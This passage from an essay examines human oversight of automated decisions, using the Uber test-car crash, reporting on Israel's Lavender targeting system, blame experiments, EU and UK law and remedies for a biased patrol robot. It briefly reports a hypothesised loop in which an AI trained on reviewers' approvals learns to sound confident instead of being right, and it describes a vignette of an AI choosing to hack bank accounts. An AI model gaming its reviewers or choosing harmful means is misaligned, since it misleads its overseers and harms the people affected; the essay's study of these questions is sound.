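The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from the road about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. A rough calculation supports this. At the car's speed of about 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking, and stopping takes another 22 metres with the grip that police estimated for that road. Without braking, the car would cover those 52 metres in 2.6 seconds, so a driver who noticed Herzberg three seconds after the radar did could still have stopped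 in time.

The operator therefore had real power to prevent the death, unlike someone who waits for the machine's warning. But Uber had made her job harder by removing the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings of how operators behaved. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when a machine nearly always works without intervention.

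Even an attentive operator could not have learned from the driver's seat how the software treated people away from crosswalks. The rule depended on where people walked, not who they were, and the crash doesn't show that it disadvantaged any group. It could disadvantage groups that live where crosswalks are scarce, but detecting that would take test results from many streets. At the crash site, the nearest crosswalks were about 115 metres away in one direction and 820 in the other.

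### Different outcomes for the operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The legal outcomes for Uber and the operator differed even more. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court gave her three years of supervised probation.

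Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even if it can't prevent a crash. The company also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. A verdict against the operator could not have corrected the faults that these changes address.

### What officers said about Lavender

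The evidence on Lavender is much weaker, because no independent agency has published the system's data. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war.

According to these officers, Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. People above a threshold become potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why people had been marked or examining the raw intelligence. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior militants.

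The sources said the only identity check required before an attack on a junior target's home was confirming that the target was male, which officers could do by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

The well-known figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one senior officer, whom the article calls B. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, B. could approve the bombing, subject to a separate check of how many bystanders it might kill. Two sources said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published later that month, attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers",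 but the original article supports it only for B.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the main claims. Its statement, printed in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls some of them "baseless in fact". The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

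The IDF also says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions. It says its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military value and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says it does not carry out strikes when that harm would be excessive, and it "outright rejects" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

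The two accounts of the checks may be compatible, since officers can ignore the rules they are given. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they say they and others did. But the accounts contradict each other about the software, and there +972 has evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous officers. It obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which a commander in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He spoke of ranking the results and setting a threshold, and stressed that people make the decisions. The lecture referred to the tool's use in 2021, so it supports the claim that the army had such software but can't show how officers used it after October 2023.

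Later work has added detail but hasn't settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools used by the Israeli military and likewise describes Lavender as assigning ratings to people. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their study, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain that such a system learns from data on a few confirmed militants and scores everyone else by statistical similarity to them. Rehak points to journalism, including +972's, for what is known about the data behind the system, so the interview isn't independent confirmation.

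*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, followed in September 2026. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports the film's allegation that the military routinely built mass civilian deaths into targeting decisions. The film adds testimony, but its officers are also anonymous, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The lack of access remains the main obstacle to knowing how long a typical check lasted.

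### What a check of the target's sex could reveal

Suppose the officers' account is accurate. Of 1,000 people the software marks, 100 are not militants, and say 10 of these 100 are women. The reviewer's check removes the 10 women but leaves 90 wrongly marked men among 990 targets, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. The sources said the army had no way of detecting a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

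The mistakes they described fell more often on some groups of men than on others. The software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with one, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, the software would tend to give civil defence workers high ratings because of how they communicate, which is algorithmic bias in the sense used here. An officer who hears a man's voice for a few seconds does not learn what his job is, and so cannot tell whether the list contains too many civil defence workers.

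The 10% error rate applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 100 of the first 1,000 people are not militants, and a lower threshold adds 500 people, of whom 200 are not militants. The error rate is then 300 out of 1,500, or 20%, and the reviewer still listens only for a man's voice. The rate also depends on the definition of an operative, which the sources said was sometimes broader and sometimes narrower.

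In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when officers can approve targets in seconds, a human sign-off on each strike reveals very little about who is being killed or on what scale. The essay, published in +972, is polemical, and its charge of genocide goes far beyond review procedures. Its narrower point about sign-offs holds for any large caseload.

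B.'s 60 checks of 20 seconds each took only 20 minutes, so the time pressure on him did not come from a shortage of time in his day. Another source defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people on the list, however, would take 18,500 hours, or about 116 days for 20 officers working eight hours a day. An army that wants to strike those people within weeks must hire many more reviewers, shorten the list or, as the officers say this one did, give up proper reviews.

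### Cummings's moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, offered an explanation of how people can approve harm so quickly. In *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004), she argued that an interface can act as a moral buffer, which distances operators from the harm they cause. The screen replaces people with symbols, and the software's recommendation seems authoritative. Operators may then treat the computer as the decision-maker and feel less accountable for the result. Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people were more willing to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks when they could not see him.

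B.'s account fits this closely. "The machine did it coldly," he told +972. "And that made it easier." He meant it partly as a defence. Everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A buffer can block an operator's rage as well as compassion. Which it mainly blocks would depend on the operator and on whether the software's targets are right, and B. could not check the targets in 20 seconds.

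The experiment with Belgian cadets partly supports Cummings's theory. The cadets felt less responsible when a computer made recommendations, but they chose about as well as before. In the die-rolling study by Köbis and colleagues, vaguer controls led to more cheating, which suggests that the design of an interface can matter a great deal. However, neither experiment varied how clearly people could see their victims, which is central to Cummings's theory.

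The moral buffer does little to explain the Uber crash, in which the operator failed to look at the road. She sat behind a windscreen, with no display between her and the person in front of the car.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator can take the moral and legal blame when a complex machine fails, even if the operator had little control over what it did. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In her comparison, the operator protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

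It follows that people would blame the nearest human even when that person could do little, and that this would take blame away from those who built or bought the system. Researchers have tested both predictions by giving people short stories about an accident and asking who was responsible.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) supports the first prediction better than the second. In two online experiments, 780 participants considered a case in which an AI triage tool misclassified a patient, who died. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the board that commissioned it. The ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only stepped in when necessary. Taking the nurse out of the loop lowered the nurse's rating a great deal, presumably because people don't expect someone to stop a decision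 they have no part in.

The second experiment also varied whether the system met the two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. When it didn't, ratings of the IT staff and the board changed significantly, while ratings of the nurse stayed the same. The researchers conclude that design failures shift blame to people higher in the organization. As Elish would expect, poor design did not excuse the nurse, but the nurse did not shield the IT staff and the board from blame either. The effect on their ratings was modest, with the conditions accounting for roughly 2% of the remaining variation for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

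Carro and Lagnado (2026) found in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that blame depends heavily on who chose the harmful act. Their British and American participants read about a person and an AI involved in hacking bank accounts, and rated the blame of each from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
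| The person asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

The second row fits the idea of a crumple zone least well, because participants blamed the machine more than the user when it had chosen the means itself. They still gave a user who had asked only for money a blame rating of 50. They rated the two parties separately, so they could blame both heavily.

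None of these stories includes a person who approves what the AI proposes. An officer like B. approved a particular killing without choosing the aim or the target, which places him somewhere between the first two rows. People's judgment of him may depend on whether they see approval as giving an order or as letting a machine carry on.

Adding other parties to the story changed ratings of the human user more than ratings of the AI. When the story also described the company that developed the system, participants judged the user less harshly, especially if the AI had chosen the means. In another version, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. An organisation that describes its system as a chain of components might therefore make the people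 who use it look less responsible.

According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, earlier research had mixed results. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed humans less than the systems. In healthcare they blamed both about equally, and in farming they blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision. If the crumple zone reflected a general tendency to blame the human, the results would be more consistent. The car studies also contrast with the Arizona case, where only the operator was criminally convicted.

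One reason may be that experimenters tell participants exactly what each party did. After a real crash, evidence about some parties emerges sooner than evidence about others. A camera inside the Uber car had filmed the operator looking down, but investigators took 20 months to publish their full account of the company's failings. Prosecutors can also convict a person for one careless act more easily than a company for a series of design decisions. The crumple zone may therefore result more from evidence and legal procedure than from how ordinary people assign blame.

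Elish's term only partly fits the operator. It describes someone who barely controlled the system, whereas she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. It does fit in that she alone faced criminal punishment for a crash that her employer's decisions had contributed to, according to the NTSB.

### What military rules ask of human judgement

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise this judgement when deciding whether to deploy the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. On bias,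 it relies on the department's ethical principles for AI, under which staff should take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The directive sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

States have discussed the same questions for years at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because no one can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles do not mention bias. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed measures to reduce both automation bias in operators and unintended bias in AI. Negotiators have since worked on possible elements of an agreement for the treaty's 2026 review conference, and their drafts have included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

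Both sets of rules mainly concern weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Lavender, as the officers describe it, suggests names to a person, and other people carry out the strike. Such a system can fall outside rules for autonomous weapons because it has a human in the loop, even if that person spends only 20 seconds on the decision and checks only the target's sex.

### The case for a named approver

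There are still good reasons to attach a person's name to each approval. Someone who may have to explain a decision in court has a motive to refuse a reckless one. If the system acts alone, relatives of the dead may face many engineers and commanders who each blame someone else, whereas a court can question a named approver. The approver can also be a witness. However reliable +972's sources are, they could describe the checks only because the army had put people in a position to see them.

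Experts quoted in +972's follow-up article similarly argued that the people in charge get too little blame when discussion focuses on killer machines. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the magazine that the technology is a problem but that how armies use it depends on "human decisions". This supports holding people accountable, though mainly those who set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

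Deterrence works best when the approver can reduce the risk. The Uber operator could have put her phone away, so her conviction may make other safety drivers more careful. If B. approved 60 men a day and 10% were not militants, six of his approvals were wrong, and he could not tell which six by listening to a voice. The threat of punishment could not have changed that, but it might have made him refuse more targets or insist on more time. That would have saved some civilians if his superiors had accepted it, but by his account they were shouting at officers to bring them more targets.

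Accountability also requires someone to release the name of the person who approved the strike. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. According to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), reporting indicates that AI systems played a role, but the Defense Department had issued no official statement four and a half months later. A military log may well record who approved the strike, but the families can't question a person whose name they don't know. If that person had as little time and information as B. describes, the families would also need the names of the people who set those limits.

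## Changes to the reviewer's task and the legal duties behind them

Civilian law is more specific than the military rules about what a reviewer must be able to do. But the most detailed European provision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, does not bind anyone yet, and the data protection rules already in force mainly cover decisions that no person meaningfully reviews.

### What Article 14 asks for

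Article 14 applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
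- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system, with a button or in a similar way, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these articles applied to the patrol robot, its manufacturer would be the provider and the security company would be the deployer.

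In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this division of labour doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider has a duty to make reviewers aware of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where it also depends on factors such as organisation and motivation. A manufacturer can put a warning on the guard's screen, but it can't stop the security company from giving the guard too many alerts. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because to prove that a guard relied too much on the robot, an inspector would need to know the right decision in each case, which is often unknown.

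The Act also doesn't specify which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. A guard could therefore have every ability on the list and still not know whether to reject the robot's extra night-time flags on group A.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can make exceptions for police and border authorities. Suppose the patrol robot wrongly matches 80 visitors from group A and 40 from group B with a list of banned people, and each guard confirms half of the wrong matches. If the guards judge independently, 20 people from group A and 10 from group B are wrongly stopped. If the second guard copies the first, the numbers are 40 and 20. Independent review by the second guard therefore halves the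 number of wrongful stops, but group A still has twice as many as group B.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
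| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that buys robots of an existing model could therefore use them for years without coming under Article 14.

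The main reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias because this would give the duty of awareness more substance.

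The entry for machinery matters most for robots. According to the law firm Cooley, most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation. These will cover AI that works as a safety component, and the amended definition excludes software that serves only convenience or efficiency. In the hospital robot, the software that prevents collisions would probably count as a safety component, but the software that decides which person in scrubs is the doctor probably would not, even though the stereotype affects that decision.

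The patrol robot might not count as high-risk under the other route either. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain biometric systems and certain uses by or for the police. A private robot that flags visitors for loitering may not be covered if it doesn't identify them or infer their emotions or ethnicity.

The Act has required providers and deployers to promote AI literacy among their staff since February 2025. The 2026 amendments weakened the wording, so companies must now "take measures to support" literacy but needn't guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

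### Data protection law and the nominal reviewer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

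The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer. If a guard actually decides whether to ban a visitor from the building, Article 22 does not apply. If the guard only clicks "approve", Article 22 still applies, but the company may claim the exemption anyway. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

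The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would go further. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which is practical advice and not a legal interpretation, recommends a presumption of automation wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An employer would then have to treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and set up effective oversight. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that this might apply often, since participants followed even severely biased advice about 90% of the time.

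Britain relaxed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach based on safeguards. A company may now usually make significant decisions by machine if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

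The new British rules define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a nominal approver no longer changes a decision's legal status. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the term in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A supervisor who can only apologise after the robot has turned someone away would fail this test. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that employers apply the idea inconsistently.

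Under these articles of the European and British rules, a visitor whom the robot bans by itself can ask for a human to review the case. Oddly, this right doesn't extend to a visitor whom a tired but genuinely involved guard bans on the robot's advice, even if the robot's bias decided the outcome. A brief stop at the gate might not be significant enough for the right to apply, with or without a guard's involvement.

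### Ben Green's burden of proof

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research indicates that people generally can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore don't prevent the harm they are meant to prevent.
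4. They nevertheless make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and allow agencies and vendors to shift the blame to the people who operate it.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the fourth step. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the vendor kept its method secret. The court relied partly on the judges' freedom to disregard the score. If judges tend to follow such scores or depart from them unfairly, that freedom gives defendants little protection.

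Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to allow the system. Under this rule, an agency couldn't answer a complaint about bias merely by pointing out that a person approves each decision.

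The second step of Green's argument is too strong as a general claim. Allegheny County's workers kept most of their tool's racial disparity out of their decisions, and recruiters at Jobindex improved on their software's gender balance. But results vary so much between workplaces that an agency can't assume its own will be good, and that is enough to justify asking for evidence.

A harder problem for Green is that an agency can't collect field data on a system it hasn't adopted. A trial with simulated cases or at a few sites would provide some evidence, though people may behave differently once the work becomes routine. A strict burden of proof could also keep a worse arrangement in place, since people who decide alone may be more biased than people using a flawed tool. An agency should therefore have to provide the same figures for its existing practice.

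Green wrote about governments. No public body votes on the robot at a private apartment complex, but a landlord or an insurer could demand the same evidence before signing a contract. The findings would depend on how the company sets up the guard's task.

### Showing the reviewer that the system may be biased

A company could display the AI's known bias beside its recommendation. Daish and colleagues tested this with a chart in their parole experiment. A red line marked how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group overall, and bars showed how much each piece of information, such as age or past crimes, contributed to the bias.

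The 48 participants, all Americans without professional experience of such decisions, saw a photograph and a short criminal history for each parole candidate. The researchers used each criminal history for Black and white men and women alike, so race and sex did not help predict reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both the advice and the chart.

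The AI and its bias were both fictitious. The researchers balanced the advice so that it was right half the time for every group, and they used a random-number generator to produce the charts. Participants therefore had no biased advice to correct. If the chart helped, it did so by changing how people thought about the candidates, not by showing them which advice to reject.

Daish and colleagues reported that the gaps in how participants treated the groups shrank when they had advice, and shrank further when they also had the chart. But the number of decisions doubled each time too, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who tosses a coin for four Black and four white candidates may well deny parole to three from one group and one from the other. That is a gap of 50 percentage points, although the coin favours nobody. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's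 gap, so gaps in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. The last row of this table shows the average gap that coin tosses would produce:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Measured gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap expected from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

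The two rows of gaps are almost identical. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. The calculation suggests that the unequal numbers did matter and that very little of the improvement came from the chart. A repeat of the experiment should use the same number of cases in every condition.

Other results don't suggest a large benefit either. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, not a significant difference. They rated the version with the chart as clearly harder to use. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% for people alone to 63% with the chart, but with the shorter blocks, each person's share was based on only a handful of denials.

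The idea may still be sound. A chart from a real audit could show the guard that the robot flags group A too often after dark, which a single picture can't show. But the guard would still have to work out which of tonight's flags were unfair.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another proposal is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this pre-commitment and expect it to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. The paper is a position paper that draws on earlier research, and it covers software agents, not robots.

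Some of that research is encouraging. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including one that required them to give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. People tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may reject the most effective designs.

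But people don't always stand by an answer they have committed to. Participants in the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first, and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Answering first probably protects a reviewer best when good evidence supports the answer, and these participants based theirs on a glimpse of a picture.

It also does not correct the reviewer's own prejudice. A guard who distrusts group A will first record a judgment based on that distrust and then take the robot's flag as confirmation.

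An independent judgement would also be hard to arrange at the gate, because the guard hears about a visitor only when the robot sends an alert, and the alert reveals the robot's classification. The company would have to mix flagged visitors with others the robot had passed. In the month with 180 flags, adding 180 unflagged visitors would double the guard's caseload. But the guard would sometimes catch people the robot had missed, and would keep practising on ordinary visitors.

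Even if the recorded first answers don't change the guard's mind, they show how often the guard would have agreed with the robot anyway, which a compliance rate alone can't show. The company could also send every disagreement to a second guard instead of asking the first to reconsider.

### Looking at results by group

Some people review a system's overall results without handling individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "over the loop" because they set objectives and check aggregate performance. They can find biases that a person approving decisions one at a time cannot see.

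Suppose again that the robot flags 12% of visitors from group A and 6% from group B. With 100 visitors from each group, a fair robot would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so a guard who noticed the gap might reasonably dismiss it. With 1,000 from each, a fair robot would produce one that large less than one time in 100,000.

Records of each stage also indicate who should act. If guards confirm half of the flags on each group, they are passing on the robot's disparity, and the manufacturer needs to examine the robot. If the robot flags 8% of each group but guards confirm 75% of the flags on group A and 50% of those on group B, the security company needs to examine its guards' decisions. Neither pattern shows whether the difference is justified, so the analyst must also compare visitors who arrived at similar hours and behaved in similar ways. In Kentucky, the analyst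 would also have had to compare counties, because judges in different counties responded differently to the advice.

To do this, the company must know which group people belong to, and European law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion and health. The 2026 amendments make such data easier to use. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, and the amendments' preamble extends this to deployers and to other AI systems. The company may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would be inadequate. It must limit access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

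These conditions suit a time-limited audit better than a permanent register of every visitor's ethnicity. A company could invite volunteers who state their own ethnic group to walk past the robot in similar clothes and at set hours. It would then not need software to guess strangers' ethnicity from their faces, a practice that could create the kind of profiling the audit is meant to detect.

Reviewing group statistics comes too late to help the people the robot has already stopped. It also doesn't give any individual a hearing, so it supports the correction claim much better than the agency claim.

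### Training and protected time

General knowledge has helped people little in the experiments so far, so training may need to be more specific. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, neither hiring experience nor taking an implicit association test clearly helped people resist biased advice. The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for guidance on when to override an AI.

Such guidance for a guard might state that a late hour alone is never a reason to stop someone. It would also explain what triggers the robot's flags and which errors the robot makes most often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers what kinds of errors to expect, how to check claims against outside evidence, and how to notice when their own attention is fading. No one has yet tested any of this with a robot that is biased against a group.

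Even a well-trained guard needs enough time to check each flag. Suppose a remote centre serves 40 sites that each send six flags a night. At three minutes per flag, checking all 240 takes 12 hours. One guard on an eight-hour shift has at most two minutes per flag, even with no breaks, while two guards have four. The company must also decide what happens when every guard is busy. Letting visitors pass until a guard is free weakens security, while holding them at the gate makes them wait, and mostly affects the group the robot flags more often.

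Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long or high-stakes reviews among several people. They would also monitor whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, which could mean that a guard has stopped reading or has become quicker with practice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance. Guards who know the company times them might also wait before clicking.

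### Authority to stop the system

A reviewer who can only reject individual flags has much less power than one who can switch off the rule behind them. If a guard can't change the rule, the system may flag the same nurse every night, and the guard has to correct the mistake each time. The EDPS illustrates this difference with the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. An external advisory group existed, but it had no power to change the algorithm.

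Article 14's stop button lets a person halt a running machine, but not decide whether the company starts it again the next morning. In a book chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink groups the Act's requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The working environment can keep overseers from using their authority. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. A guard, for example, may lose their job for letting in one burglar but face no consequences for stopping fifty harmless visitors.

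A company could reduce this pressure by setting a limit in advance. It might, for example, suspend the night-time rule whenever harmless visitors from one group are more than 1.25 times as likely to be stopped as those from the other, once there are enough cases to rule out chance. Nobody would then need the courage to propose the suspension. Guards could still halt the robot at once in an emergency, and someone who doesn't profit from its use would decide when to restart it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which nobody reviews output if they benefit from approving it.

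Stopping the robot also has to be safe. A patrol robot can usually stand still, but in a doorway it may block an ambulance crew. Gaube and colleagues propose a template for documenting oversight, which would be a natural place to record who may stop the robot, who may restart it and what it does in between.

### Practice without the machine

Mitchell and colleagues, like Vallor, expect people who supervise machines to lose the skills they need for the job: "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament warned during the drafting of the AI Act that people who work with AI systems miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills, but the final Act's preamble omits this warning.

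Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI as a remedy. At the gate, that could mean one shift in five without the robot. Nobody knows whether this is enough to maintain moral judgement, or whether practice without feedback maintains it at all. A guard who stops the wrong people without the robot's help and never finds out could just be practising a prejudice. The shifts would be more useful if guards later learned why the people they had stopped were there.

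Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the machine worse, though they have not measured it. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to sound confident instead of being right. A robot maker can reduce this risk by not treating a guard's approval as proof that a flag was correct.

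### The people around the reviewer

All of these remedies treat oversight as one person supervising one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people, including colleagues, developers and the people affected by the decisions. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, she argues that professionals build and maintain their expertise by working with others. A guard who used to ask a colleague when unsure about a visitor may stop asking once the robot supplies a confident score. Banks fears that the guard will then learn less and become less willing to accept criticism.

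On this view, the security company should have guards discuss disputed cases with each other and put them in touch with the engineers. A guard who reports that the robot keeps flagging night-shift nurses can prompt a repair, which overriding individual flags would not do. Residents and visitors could also report patterns if someone at the company were responsible for listening to them.

Banks offers a theory but doesn't test it. Daish and colleagues cite research in which group decisions reduced the influence of social bias, but also research in which members of cohesive groups put agreement ahead of accuracy. Guards who share a prejudice may only confirm it when they meet. The company could have each guard write down a judgement before the discussion, which would at least preserve any disagreement.

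Several of the other proposals are just as uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues label two of their monitoring methods as new. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and the other whether an AI's style changes as its reviewer tires. They want companies to combine several measures, but no trial has tested such a combination or measured its effect on fairness between groups, so a company that adopts them has to test them itself.

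### A test that a robot maker could run

Hospitals and airports already have ways of checking whether people notice rare problems, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. They would plant known errors in a system's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A maker of patrol robots could extend the idea to bias:

1. Record several thousand staged visits with actors from different groups. Film each scene more than once with the same script, so that a visitor from group A and one from group B do exactly the same thing.
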